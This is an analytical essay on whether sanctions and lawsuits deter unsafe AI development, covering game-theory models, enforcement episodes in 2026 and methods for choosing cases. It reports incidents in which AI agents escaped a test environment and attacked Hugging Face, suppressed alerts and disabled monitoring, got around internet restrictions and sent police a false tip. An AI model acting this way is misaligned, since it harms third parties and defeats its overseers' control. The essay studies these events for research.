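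Some measures in New York could raise the chance of detection. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state's attorney general announced a unit for AI enforcement in November 2026, and RAISE Act 2.0 would require annual outside safety audits. Detection may still be difficult, because a developer does not always know what its own systems have done. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, describes an AI agent at Anthropic that filled in government visa forms and sent the police a false tip. Anthropic told the governments involved months later, apparently because it had only just found the incidents in its logs.

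### Costs beyond the fine

For a large developer, losing access to a market could cost more than most of these fines. If a company earns $20 billion a year and a tenth of that comes from one country, a 30-day ban there would cost it about $160 million in sales, more than the $90 million it could owe under RAISE Act 2.0 for a repeat violation lasting 30 days. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing.

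A government can threaten a ban without writing it into law. Kahn writes that the Trump administration described its requests to AI companies as voluntary but strongly implied that it would restrict the release of their products if they refused. He also reports growing interest in strict liability, under which a company must pay for harm it causes even if it was not careless. Strict liability could make *S* much larger than any fixed fine, because the payment would rise with the damage.

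Adding these costs can overstate their effect, because they have different probabilities. A ban that would also hurt the country imposing it may not be very credible. If a developer sees a 20% chance of a $3 million fine and a 1% chance of a ban that would lose it $1 billion in sales, the fine adds $600,000 to its expected loss and the ban adds $10 million. If the developer is sure the government won't impose the ban, its expected loss falls from $10.6 million to $600,000.

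### What nobody has measured

The main objection to this approach is that its answers depend on payoffs nobody has measured. In Han and colleagues' model, if the risk of disaster is 50% and safety tests add two months to a four-month project (*s* = 1.5), regulation could help. If the tests instead add four months to a two-month project (*s* = 3), the lower threshold rises to 67%, above the 50% risk, and the model implies that regulation would do harm. A researcher can therefore reach either conclusion by choosing *s*.

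Developers may also respond to incentives differently from the imitators in the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a version of the race. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Depending on the group, a player who always chose the unsafe option had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback after winning or tying the race. The unsafe option had a higher payoff than the safe one in every round. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reproduces the game, lists payoffs of 2.4 for the unsafe option and 1 for the safe option against a safe rival, and 2 and 0.6 against an unsafe rival.

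Players in the 90% group did not choose the unsafe option significantly less often than those in the 60% group. Players were more likely to choose it after their rival had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these last two comparisons, so both findings need confirmation. The players were also not companies, and they risked a setback in a game, not a fine. Still, the results suggest that a sanction on every competitor might work better than the same sanction on one, because a developer has less to gain from going ahead if its rivals are also holding back.

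Researchers can use a model to identify which measurements would change their answer about whether sanctions deter unsafe development. In a short race for a large prize, the time developers save by skipping safety work matters, and they could find this out from their own project schedules. In a long race, how often somebody discovers a violation matters more.

Researchers can sometimes reach a conclusion without precise measurements by using ranges, as the National Research Council's committee recommended. Suppose developers would gain between $20 million and $200 million from an untested release, and think the chance of punishment is between 5% and 30%. The sanction needed to deter them would then be between $67 million and $4 billion. A $3 million fine is too small for any combination of these values, so better data would not change that conclusion. Better data would matter a great deal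 for a $600 million fine, which could outweigh a gain of up to $30 million if developers put the chance of punishment at 5%, and up to $180 million if they put it at 30%.

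## Sanctions against AI developers up to December 2026

Most official actions against AI developers in 2026 were investigations or lawsuits, which can take years to produce a penalty. Two measures restricted a developer straight away. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and an export-control directive led Anthropic to disable two new models. OpenAI also held back work without an order from a court or regulator.

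### The Pentagon blacklists Anthropic

Anthropic supplied Claude to the US military on terms that ruled out using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, but Anthropic refused.

That day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon's concern with such risks is normally that a foreign adversary might use a supplier to sabotage military systems. The designation threatened Anthropic's business with military contractors as well as with the Pentagon.

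No law required Anthropic to set these limits. The government penalized the company for keeping them, so the sanction weakened the incentive for restraint. Officials justified the sanction by saying that a supplier should not decide how the military uses a lawful tool, while Anthropic said the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety.

Anthropic kept both limits and sued in March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction against the measures, finding that Anthropic was likely to show that the government had illegally retaliated against it for speaking publicly about the dispute. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered Anthropic's challenge. Both rulings were interim, so neither settled whether the blacklisting was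 lawful.

### The export-control directive of June

On 9 June, Anthropic described its tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

On 12 June the US government issued an export-control directive that led Anthropic to disable both models. Anthropic changed the models' safeguards, and the government lifted the directive on 30 June.

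Export controls govern who may receive a technology. They don't in themselves require a developer to run particular safety tests, so the directive alone doesn't show that the original release was unsafe AI development.

The sequence also leaves it unclear whether officials demanded the new safeguards or Anthropic had planned them anyway.

### The Hugging Face attack

Most of the later actions concern an incident at OpenAI in July. The company was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. Some agents got out of a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives California's estimate that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed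 five customer datasets.

OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. It says it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. In a report of 26 August, it acknowledged that the models had bypassed its controls and also compromised parts of its own research systems. It promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

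State officials responded in August. City & State PA's *Sunday calls for transparency from OpenAI after unprecedented Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded more information from OpenAI. Iowa's attorney general, another member, said OpenAI had badly managed a security test. The coalition claimed that OpenAI was unable or unwilling to make its products safe, and that this put the states at imminent risk of substantial harm. A demand for information is a small burden for a company, but OpenAI learned from this one that officials with the power to sue were looking at the incident.

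### OpenAI's pauses in August

OpenAI was preparing to release a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

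On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause lasted two weeks and covered training to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The company began releasing Astra on 3 September.

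No authority had ordered these pauses, and OpenAI was applying its own rule. But Florida had been suing the company over ChatGPT since June, and OpenAI could reasonably expect more lawsuits after July. It also had reasons to stop apart from the lawsuits, since the agents had broken into its own systems.

### The European Commission asks for information

On 2 August the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose AI models. It sent its first information requests to such companies that month.

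Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission ask a provider for documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The immediate threat is therefore a fine for how the provider answers. The Commission could fine the provider for breaking the Act's safety rules later, if it found a violation.

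A provider can receive a request without having broken the law. The Act requires officials to protect the confidential information they collect, so outsiders might not learn whether a provider changed its safeguards while preparing its answer.

### The Midas Project and SB 53

On 14 September the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, at least three times in 2026. The law, which took effect on 1 January, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

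Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, describes the alleged violations. In May OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which committed it to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk:

- offensive hacking
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control, meaning that an AI system escapes human direction

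OpenAI was supposed to assign each model one of three tiers for each risk, and the tier would determine which safeguards the model needed. But OpenAI published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its existing practices matched the requirements of particular laws. The Midas Project replies that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack made prominent.

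The two sides mostly agree about what OpenAI published but disagree about whether the May document created a separate duty to assign tiers. If it did, OpenAI could have broken SB 53 even if Astra's safeguards were adequate. Otherwise, the company could have obeyed the law without ever publishing an assessment of the risk that agents would escape.

A non-profit watchdog had made a similar accusation in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). OpenAI disputed it too. Neither accusation was a sanction, because only California's attorney general can sue for the law's penalties.

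### OpenAI stops training its most capable models

OpenAI announced a wider pause on Friday 25 September. It stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

News organisations gave different accounts of what triggered OpenAI's pause in training. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), pointed to an agent getting around internet restrictions during training on 20 September. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), connected the pause with earlier incidents involving US government websites. Both explanations could be partly right, since a new incident would be more alarming after several others.

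The following Monday, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company had planned to release it publicly in October, but in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorized to do.

The failed tests could plausibly explain the decision to shelve the model, even without any outside threat. But fear of a sanction can't be ruled out, because OpenAI was already facing lawsuits and a public argument about its safety record.

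### Florida asks a judge to intervene

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. In the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state accuses them of concealing serious risks while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development* lists the legal grounds as deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, failure to warn and public nuisance. The state also asks the court to hold Altman personally liable.

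The case began mainly as a dispute about a finished product. Prosecutors had reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and a man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI has said ChatGPT was not responsible for the crime.

The parties first had to settle which court would hear the case. Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reports that a federal judge returned it to Florida state court in mid-September.

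On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction that would extend the case to how OpenAI builds its models. It would bar the company from developing any new model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists the other requests, which include keeping ChatGPT away from minors in Florida and stopping OpenAI from misrepresenting its safety.

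The motion cited recent calls by Altman and other technology leaders for governments to help slow AI development. Uthmeier's lawyers wrote that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". Uthmeier also invited Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said.

OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and would work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". The pause came three days before the motion, so the motion cannot have caused it, although OpenAI may have expected further action in the case, which was already four months old.

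Florida's proposed injunction would still have required OpenAI to get someone else's approval before resuming, whereas under its own pause the company could decide when its safeguards were good enough. The injunction would also have covered all new models.

FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reported that the decision was up to the judge. In late October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* described the request without mentioning a ruling. It also notes that Florida's approach conflicts with the Trump administration's preference for light regulation. In December 2025, Trump had signed an executive order calling for one "minimally burdensome" national standard to replace differing state rules.

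### The Federal Trade Commission inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices. On 30 September one of its officials confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

According to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), the FTC's inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. The attack therefore can't have been the original reason for the inquiry, though the agency could have added it later.

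OpenAI may have learned of the inquiry from the FTC well before the public did, which complicates any comparison of its behaviour before and after the announcement. If so, its August and September pauses came after it knew that a federal agency was investigating. A researcher would need to know when each company first heard from the FTC. An inquiry can also end without any allegation that a company broke the law.

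### California's subpoena and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) on 30 September as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and other security incidents. He announced the subpoena the next day.

OpenAI said at the time that it looked forward to working with Bonta's office. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the company described steps it had already taken, including stronger safeguards across its research systems, a wider review of what its models had done, and notices to affected organisations.

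In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta says OpenAI responded to questions with "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. He accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

He filed the complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The complaint's title page cites two laws:

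- the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices
- a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, which are harms to a community or a large number of people

The title page does not list SB 53, even though California wrote that law for companies such as OpenAI. The Unfair Competition Law allows claims based on breaches of other statutes, so the case could still raise questions about SB 53. Using the Unfair Competition Law also lets Bonta argue that OpenAI misled the public, whether or not the company broke its published framework.

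#### What California alleges

Bonta argues that the July attack was foreseeable. He says OpenAI removed protections from models it knew to be dangerous, then tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also claims that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It had meanwhile assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control.

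According to the complaint, OpenAI lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, a figure the company had given to investigators. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27. IBTimes UK points out that the larger figure does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks, since an agent can act outside its instructions without breaking into anyone's computer.

A researcher who relied on OpenAI's disclosures would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents the company later acknowledged. Another developer might look safer only because nobody had subpoenaed it.

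Bonta also cites events after the subpoena. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models get harder to supervise as they become more capable. These disclosures support Bonta's claim that the danger continued, but they are also examples of the openness OpenAI says it has shown.

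OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with it since July and would continue to cooperate with Bonta's office. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the same reply.

#### What California wants

California is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged violations, remove the danger to the public, return money it obtained improperly, and give up any profits from the violations.

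The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted differently, for example by treating every misleading statement to a customer as a violation. For a company of OpenAI's size, the orders and the loss of profits could matter more than the penalties.

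The lawsuit also carries some risk for the state. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. This investment had helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. OpenAI might once have doubted that California would act against a company so important to the state's finances.

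On 22 November Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter, writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). These were still allegations, and coverage that month reported no court finding that OpenAI had broken the law.

### A complaint against five companies

A group of non-profits prepared a broader case for the same court four days before California sued. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The other plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

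They rely on the Unfair Competition Law, as California does, and ask for court orders to change the companies' conduct. They argue that the July attack was one of many events in which AI models acted without human control. Their examples include a false report to the Philadelphia police that involved an Anthropic model.

Private groups brought this complaint, so any sanction would have to come from the court. OpenAI could not object that the plaintiffs had singled it out, because competing developers would face restrictions at the same time if the case succeeded.

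### The episodes side by side

The table's last column is blank because the answers depend on the coding rule. The table lists OpenAI's voluntary pauses and the private accusations alongside official actions, although a study may exclude the pauses and accusations.

| Date in 2026 | What the developer had done | Rule at issue | Threat or sanction | What the developer did next | Main dispute | Success or failure |
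|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to April | Anthropic refused to allow two military uses of Claude | Pentagon's demand for any lawful use; supply-chain laws | Blacklisting | Kept its limits and sued | Whether the government acted for security reasons or in retaliation | |
| 12 to 30 June | Anthropic had introduced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls | Directive affecting both models | Disabled both and changed their safeguards | How far the directive caused the changes | |
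| August | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | None named here | Demand for information from 15 states | Published a report and promised stronger safeguards | Whether OpenAI could make its products safe | |
| August | OpenAI was preparing GPT-6 Astra after the July attack | OpenAI's own policy | No formal sanction | Paused some work, then released Astra | Whether it feared legal action or only the danger itself | |
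| August | Companies provided general-purpose models in the EU | EU AI Act | Information requests, with fines for misleading answers | Effect on safeguards not established | Whether any provider had broken the Act | |
| 14 September | OpenAI released models without publishing risk tiers | SB 53 | Accusation by the Midas Project | Said it had complied | Whether its May framework required the tiers | |
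| 25 to 28 September | OpenAI's agents had escaped controls, and GPT-6.1 Astra did poorly in safety tests | OpenAI's own safety requirements | No formal sanction | Paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Which incident prompted the pause, and whether legal pressure contributed | |
| 1 June and 28 September | OpenAI marketed ChatGPT and continued to develop new models | Florida's trade-practices law, negligence, failure to warn and public nuisance | Lawsuit, then request for an injunction | Pointed to the pause it had already announced | Whether the product was unsafe and OpenAI needed outside approval | |
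| 30 September (confirmed) | Anthropic, OpenAI and others developed advanced models | FTC's powers over business practices | Federal inquiry | Effect on safeguards not established | What the companies knew about the inquiry, and when | |
| 12 November | Five companies developed models that allegedly acted outside human control | California's Unfair Competition Law | Private complaint seeking court orders | Effect on safeguards not established | Whether the companies' practices were unlawful | |
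| 30 September and 16 November | OpenAI tested agents that escaped and attacked Hugging Face | California's Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance law | Subpoena, then lawsuit | Said it was cooperating and had strengthened its safeguards | Whether OpenAI misled the public and withheld information | |

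## Which episodes belong in the case set

Researchers have to decide which of that table's 11 rows to study before they can fill in its last column. Huth and Russett would keep the episodes in which an authority openly threatened a developer. Lebow and Stein would also want evidence that the developer had meant to break a rule. Fearon would add developers that followed the rules because they feared a sanction. Economists who reason from incentives can make a prediction without any cases, but they need cases to test it.

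### Choosing cases by how they ended

We can be misled about restraint if we collect only developers that held back and look for what they have in common. The political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) shows how this happens in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*.

To explain why a few developing countries had grown so fast, scholars usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, where governments tightly controlled workers during the years of fastest growth. Many concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow, but they hadn't checked whether slow-growing countries repressed their workers just as much.

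Geddes scored developing countries from 1, where unions were free and strikes fairly common, to 4, where the government banned or fully controlled unions, strikes never happened, or workers faced severe violence. She then compared the scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982.

| Countries compared | Share of the variation in growth that repression accounted for |
|---|---|
| The five fast growers | None (all five had fairly high repression) |
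| East Asia | 56% |
| Countries at least as advanced as South Korea | 1% |
| The developing world | 7%, with slightly slower growth where repression was higher |

Choosing to study East Asia had much the same effect as choosing fast-growing economies, even if a specialist chose the region for other reasons. Its economies grew by 5.2% a year on average, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa. Geddes adds that her simple comparison does not rule out an effect of repression, since other factors could be hiding it.

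A study of AI that included only episodes in which developers stopped could lead a researcher to conclude too readily that pressure makes them stop. OpenAI paused training in August and September, and Anthropic disabled two models in June, when both companies were under legal or government pressure. But OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, although Florida had been suing it since 1 June. Anthropic kept its limits on military use after the Pentagon blacklisted it.

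Studying a single company, like studying East Asia, can amount to selecting cases by their outcome. OpenAI appears in at least eight of the 11 rows, partly because its agents attacked Hugging Face. A researcher who chose OpenAI because its record is the best documented would in effect be choosing a company that had a serious safety failure.

Counterexamples also have limits. Geddes questioned Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions*, which links revolutions to military threats from abroad. Jasjeet Sekhon, another political scientist, replied that Geddes's evidence is compelling only against the claim that revolutions require a foreign threat or always follow one. Foreign threats might still make revolution more likely. Similarly, one developer ignoring a fine does not refute the claim that fines reduce violations.

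Some researchers defend choosing cases by outcome. *Analytic Induction for Social Research* discusses invented data on business graduates, in which 82% of those earning more than $100,000 had taken three or four accounting courses. A researcher who looked only at the high earners could notice this, but could not tell whether the courses had raised anyone's income, because the low earners might have taken just as many.

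Choosing cases by their outcome works better for testing whether a condition is necessary for that outcome. Mahoney and Goertz, in *A Tale of Two Cultures*, report that methodologists mostly accept it for that purpose. Suppose someone claims that developers pause profitable work only when an authority orders them to. A researcher can test this by looking only at pauses, and OpenAI's pause in August is a counterexample.

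### Negative cases that could have gone the other way

For most other questions, researchers need negative cases, in which the outcome under study did not happen. Many such cases are uninformative. For example, companies that don't develop AI have never released a dangerous AI model, but that doesn't help to explain AI safety. In *The Possibility Principle*, Mahoney and Goertz (2004) advise researchers to include a negative case only if the outcome was possible. For a law on advanced AI models, that would exclude companies with no means of breaking it.

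Including such companies can distort a comparison in either direction. *Analytic Induction for Social Research* warns that irrelevant cases can make a relationship look stronger than it is. *Appendix F*, which explains how a study of government intervention chose its cases, discusses the danger that such cases hide a real relationship.

Suppose 20 developers can build a dangerous model. Ten face a credible threat of sanctions, and two of them break the rule. Five of the other ten break it. A researcher then adds 80 companies that could not build such a model, so none of them breaks the rule.

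| The 80 extra companies | Violations under threat | Violations without a threat | Apparent effect of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 2 of 10 (20%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 60% fewer violations |
| All face the threat | 2 of 90 (2%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 96% fewer |
| None faces the threat | 2 of 10 (20%) | 5 of 90 (6%) | More than three times as many |
| Half face the threat | 2 of 50 (4%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 60% fewer, but a gap of only 6 percentage points |

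Deciding what was possible takes judgement. *Analytic Induction for Social Research* gives the example of mass protests against spending cuts that the International Monetary Fund demands in return for easing a country's debts. A researcher could treat every poorer country as a candidate for such protests, or only heavily indebted ones, or only those facing severe demands. Each step makes the comparison more relevant but leaves fewer cases. *Appendix F* objects that people can always dispute the cut-off, and reports that using either the median or the average of each factor ruled out only a negligible number of cases.

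For AI, a researcher might include only companies that had enough chips and staff to train a model the law covers. The researcher should judge this from each company's position before the law. A company might decide not to buy chips because it expects a penalty for the model it had planned. A researcher who judged its capacity a year later would think it couldn't have broken the law, and would wrongly exclude a case where deterrence worked. If the government had blocked the purchase instead, the company should be excluded, because that is prevention rather than deterrence.

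The rule should also not require proof that the company intended a violation. That is a much higher standard than possibility, and it would exclude many of the cases that Lebow and Stein discarded.

### One event, several base rates

Suppose somebody asks in December 2026 how likely California's lawsuit is to change OpenAI's conduct. A common approach is to use the success rate of a group of similar events, which forecasters call a base rate. But the lawsuit fits several such groups.

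| What the lawsuit might resemble | Success rate in earlier research |
|---|---|
| A military threat to protect another country | 59% |
| An economic sanction | 34% |
| A threat of economic sanctions, before any begin | 21% |
| A sanction against a nuclear weapons programme already under way | 14% |

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Researchers can't observe the probability of a single event, only how often something happens in a group, and that frequency depends on the group they choose. A narrow group, such as state lawsuits over escaped AI agents, would closely resemble California's case but contain no finished cases, while a broad group would contain hundreds of cases that differ from California's in important ways.

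Researchers can at least choose the group before they know its success rate, and explain why the shared features should matter to the target. On that basis, the military threats are the least suitable of the four groups. They were attempts to prevent an attack, while California wants OpenAI to change conduct that California says is already under way. Success rates in the other three groups range from 14% to 34%, and that range is a fairer starting point than any single rate.

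### Lists of technologies that people gave up

Some researchers look for precedents among technologies that people could have pursued but didn't.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, includes a case if an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect that actor. The group finds candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading related work, then chooses a promising one to investigate.

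AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three investigated cases: geoengineering (large-scale intervention to cool the climate), nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also names candidates the group had not investigated, including airships, human genetic engineering, and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

The three cases help show how restraint comes about. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, climate scientists and activists effectively prevented research on geoengineering. Safety rules made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build, and ethics boards kept infection trials rare. Only some of this restraint is deterrence, since a company may abandon a reactor because a properly built one would lose money rather than because it fears a penalty for cutting corners.

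AI Impacts' biggest doubt about its own cases is who would have gained. Earlier Covid vaccines could have saved many thousands of lives, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more by finishing sooner. If not, they weren't resisting much temptation.

Matthijs Maas, who works on the law and governance of AI, has a longer list with looser criteria. It covers strategically promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, for almost any reason. For example, the Soviet Union cancelled an early version of the internet, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on radiological weapons. France abandoned hovertrains because of conflicts of interest among officials.

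The mechanised sawmill is the entry closest to deterrence. English inventors and investors neglected it for centuries, apparently because many of them wrongly believed that Parliament had banned it.

Maas warns that many of his cases need more research. It is often hard to tell whether people gave up a technology because of its risks or because they thought it wouldn't work. He also thinks such lists understate how often restraint occurs, since projects that nobody built leave few records.

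The compiler of another collection asked whether warning shots, events that make an extreme risk obvious to governments and the public, led to international agreements. The compiler favoured well-documented events that people often mention in debates about AI and that were followed by varying amounts of cooperation. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 led to no treaty. Governments agreed two binding conventions within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. They agreed the Montreal Protocol two years after scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, but took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty after Covid.

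The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI has called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", which may invite comparison with the cases in the collection. The collection includes failures as well as successes, so it can suggest why some warnings lead to action. It lists five conditions that help, including clear evidence of who caused the harm and an international body ready to act. But a handful of cases could fit many other explanations, and a treaty between governments is a different outcome from a company's decision to obey a law.

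All these collections show that people sometimes hold back from a valuable technology, but not how often. Fifty restrained technologies would be half of all candidates if there had been 100, but only 1% if there had been 5,000. Maas's entry on nuclear weapons comes closest to giving a denominator, with 31 to 38 programmes that governments started or considered, most of which they abandoned. That rate includes programmes abandoned for any reason, so it does not isolate the effect of sanctions.

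### Four case sets for AI

A study of AI sanctions could include only those an authority has imposed, or also those it has threatened. It could instead start from every major model release covered by a law with penalties, or set AI episodes aside and rely on analogies from nuclear, biological and other technologies. The table applies the first three rules to the episodes of 2026 and omits the fourth, which would exclude them all.

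| Episode | Sanctions imposed | Sanctions threatened or imposed | Major releases under a penalty law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon blacklists Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| June export-control directive | Yes | Yes | Yes, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Demand for information from 15 states | No | Only as an implied threat | No |
| OpenAI's August pauses | No | No | Yes, GPT-6 Astra |
| EU information requests | No | Yes, fines for misleading answers | Unclear which releases they concern |
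| Midas Project's accusation | No | No | Yes, the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI's September pause | No | No | No, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Florida's lawsuit | Yes | Yes | No |
| FTC inquiry | No | Only as an implied threat | No |
| Non-profits' complaint against five companies | No | No | No |
| California's subpoena and lawsuit | Yes | Yes | No, the attack happened during testing |
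| **Episodes admitted** | **4** | **5, or 7 with implied threats** | **3** |

The first set has four episodes because the definition of a sanction used here includes lawsuits. If the definition were limited to penalties and restrictions that had already taken effect, only the Pentagon's blacklisting and the June directive would remain. Neither clearly punished a developer for skipping a safeguard that a stated rule required, so a study of completed sanctions for unsafe AI development would have no clear cases.

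The set could also grow. According to the Associated Press, at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm they blame on ChatGPT when California filed its case. If Florida is one of the eight, adding the others would raise the total from four to at least 11. But similar lawsuits against one company over one product are not independent tests, so the rule would have to specify when to count them as one episode.

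Lebow and Stein's method suits this set because the episodes are few and lawsuits can produce internal documents. But the method also favours their pessimistic conclusion, because it leaves out every success of general deterrence.

Adding threats produces the set that Huth and Russett would recognise and includes cases in which a developer backs down before a sanction begins. An episode's recorded result can then depend on when the study ends. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena later that month. OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards, and California sued in November. On 1 November, a coder might have recorded that the threat had worked without a lawsuit. Two weeks later, the coder would have had to move the episode into the first set and reconsider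 the result.

The rule based on releases comes closest to what Fearon wants, because it can admit developers that obeyed the law and never attracted an authority's attention. The three episodes it admits contain five different releases, all by companies that drew an accusation or a government order. A complete list would add every other covered release, including the uneventful ones. If four of 40 releases broke the law, the compliance rate would be 90%. That rate could overstate deterrence, because most of the developers might have complied anyway.

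A less obvious flaw in this rule is that a list of releases selects cases by outcome, because it omits models that developers decided not to release. GPT-6.1 Astra is missing for that reason, even though a successful sanction might lead a developer to shelve a model. The Hugging Face attack is missing because it happened during testing.

A better set would include an entry for every developer the law covers in each quarter, whether or not the developer released anything. This would bring both episodes back into the set. Researchers could compare those quarters with the same developers' conduct before the law, or with the conduct of similar developers it doesn't cover. Of the four sets, this revised version is the best suited to testing general deterrence, although it would take the most work to compile.

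Analogies offer far more cases, including the nuclear programmes that Miller studied and hundreds of threats of economic sanctions. Two of the three cases AI Impacts investigated, nuclear power and vaccine trials, involve regulators that could punish a company. The third, geoengineering, would be excluded if the selection rule required a threat from an authority.

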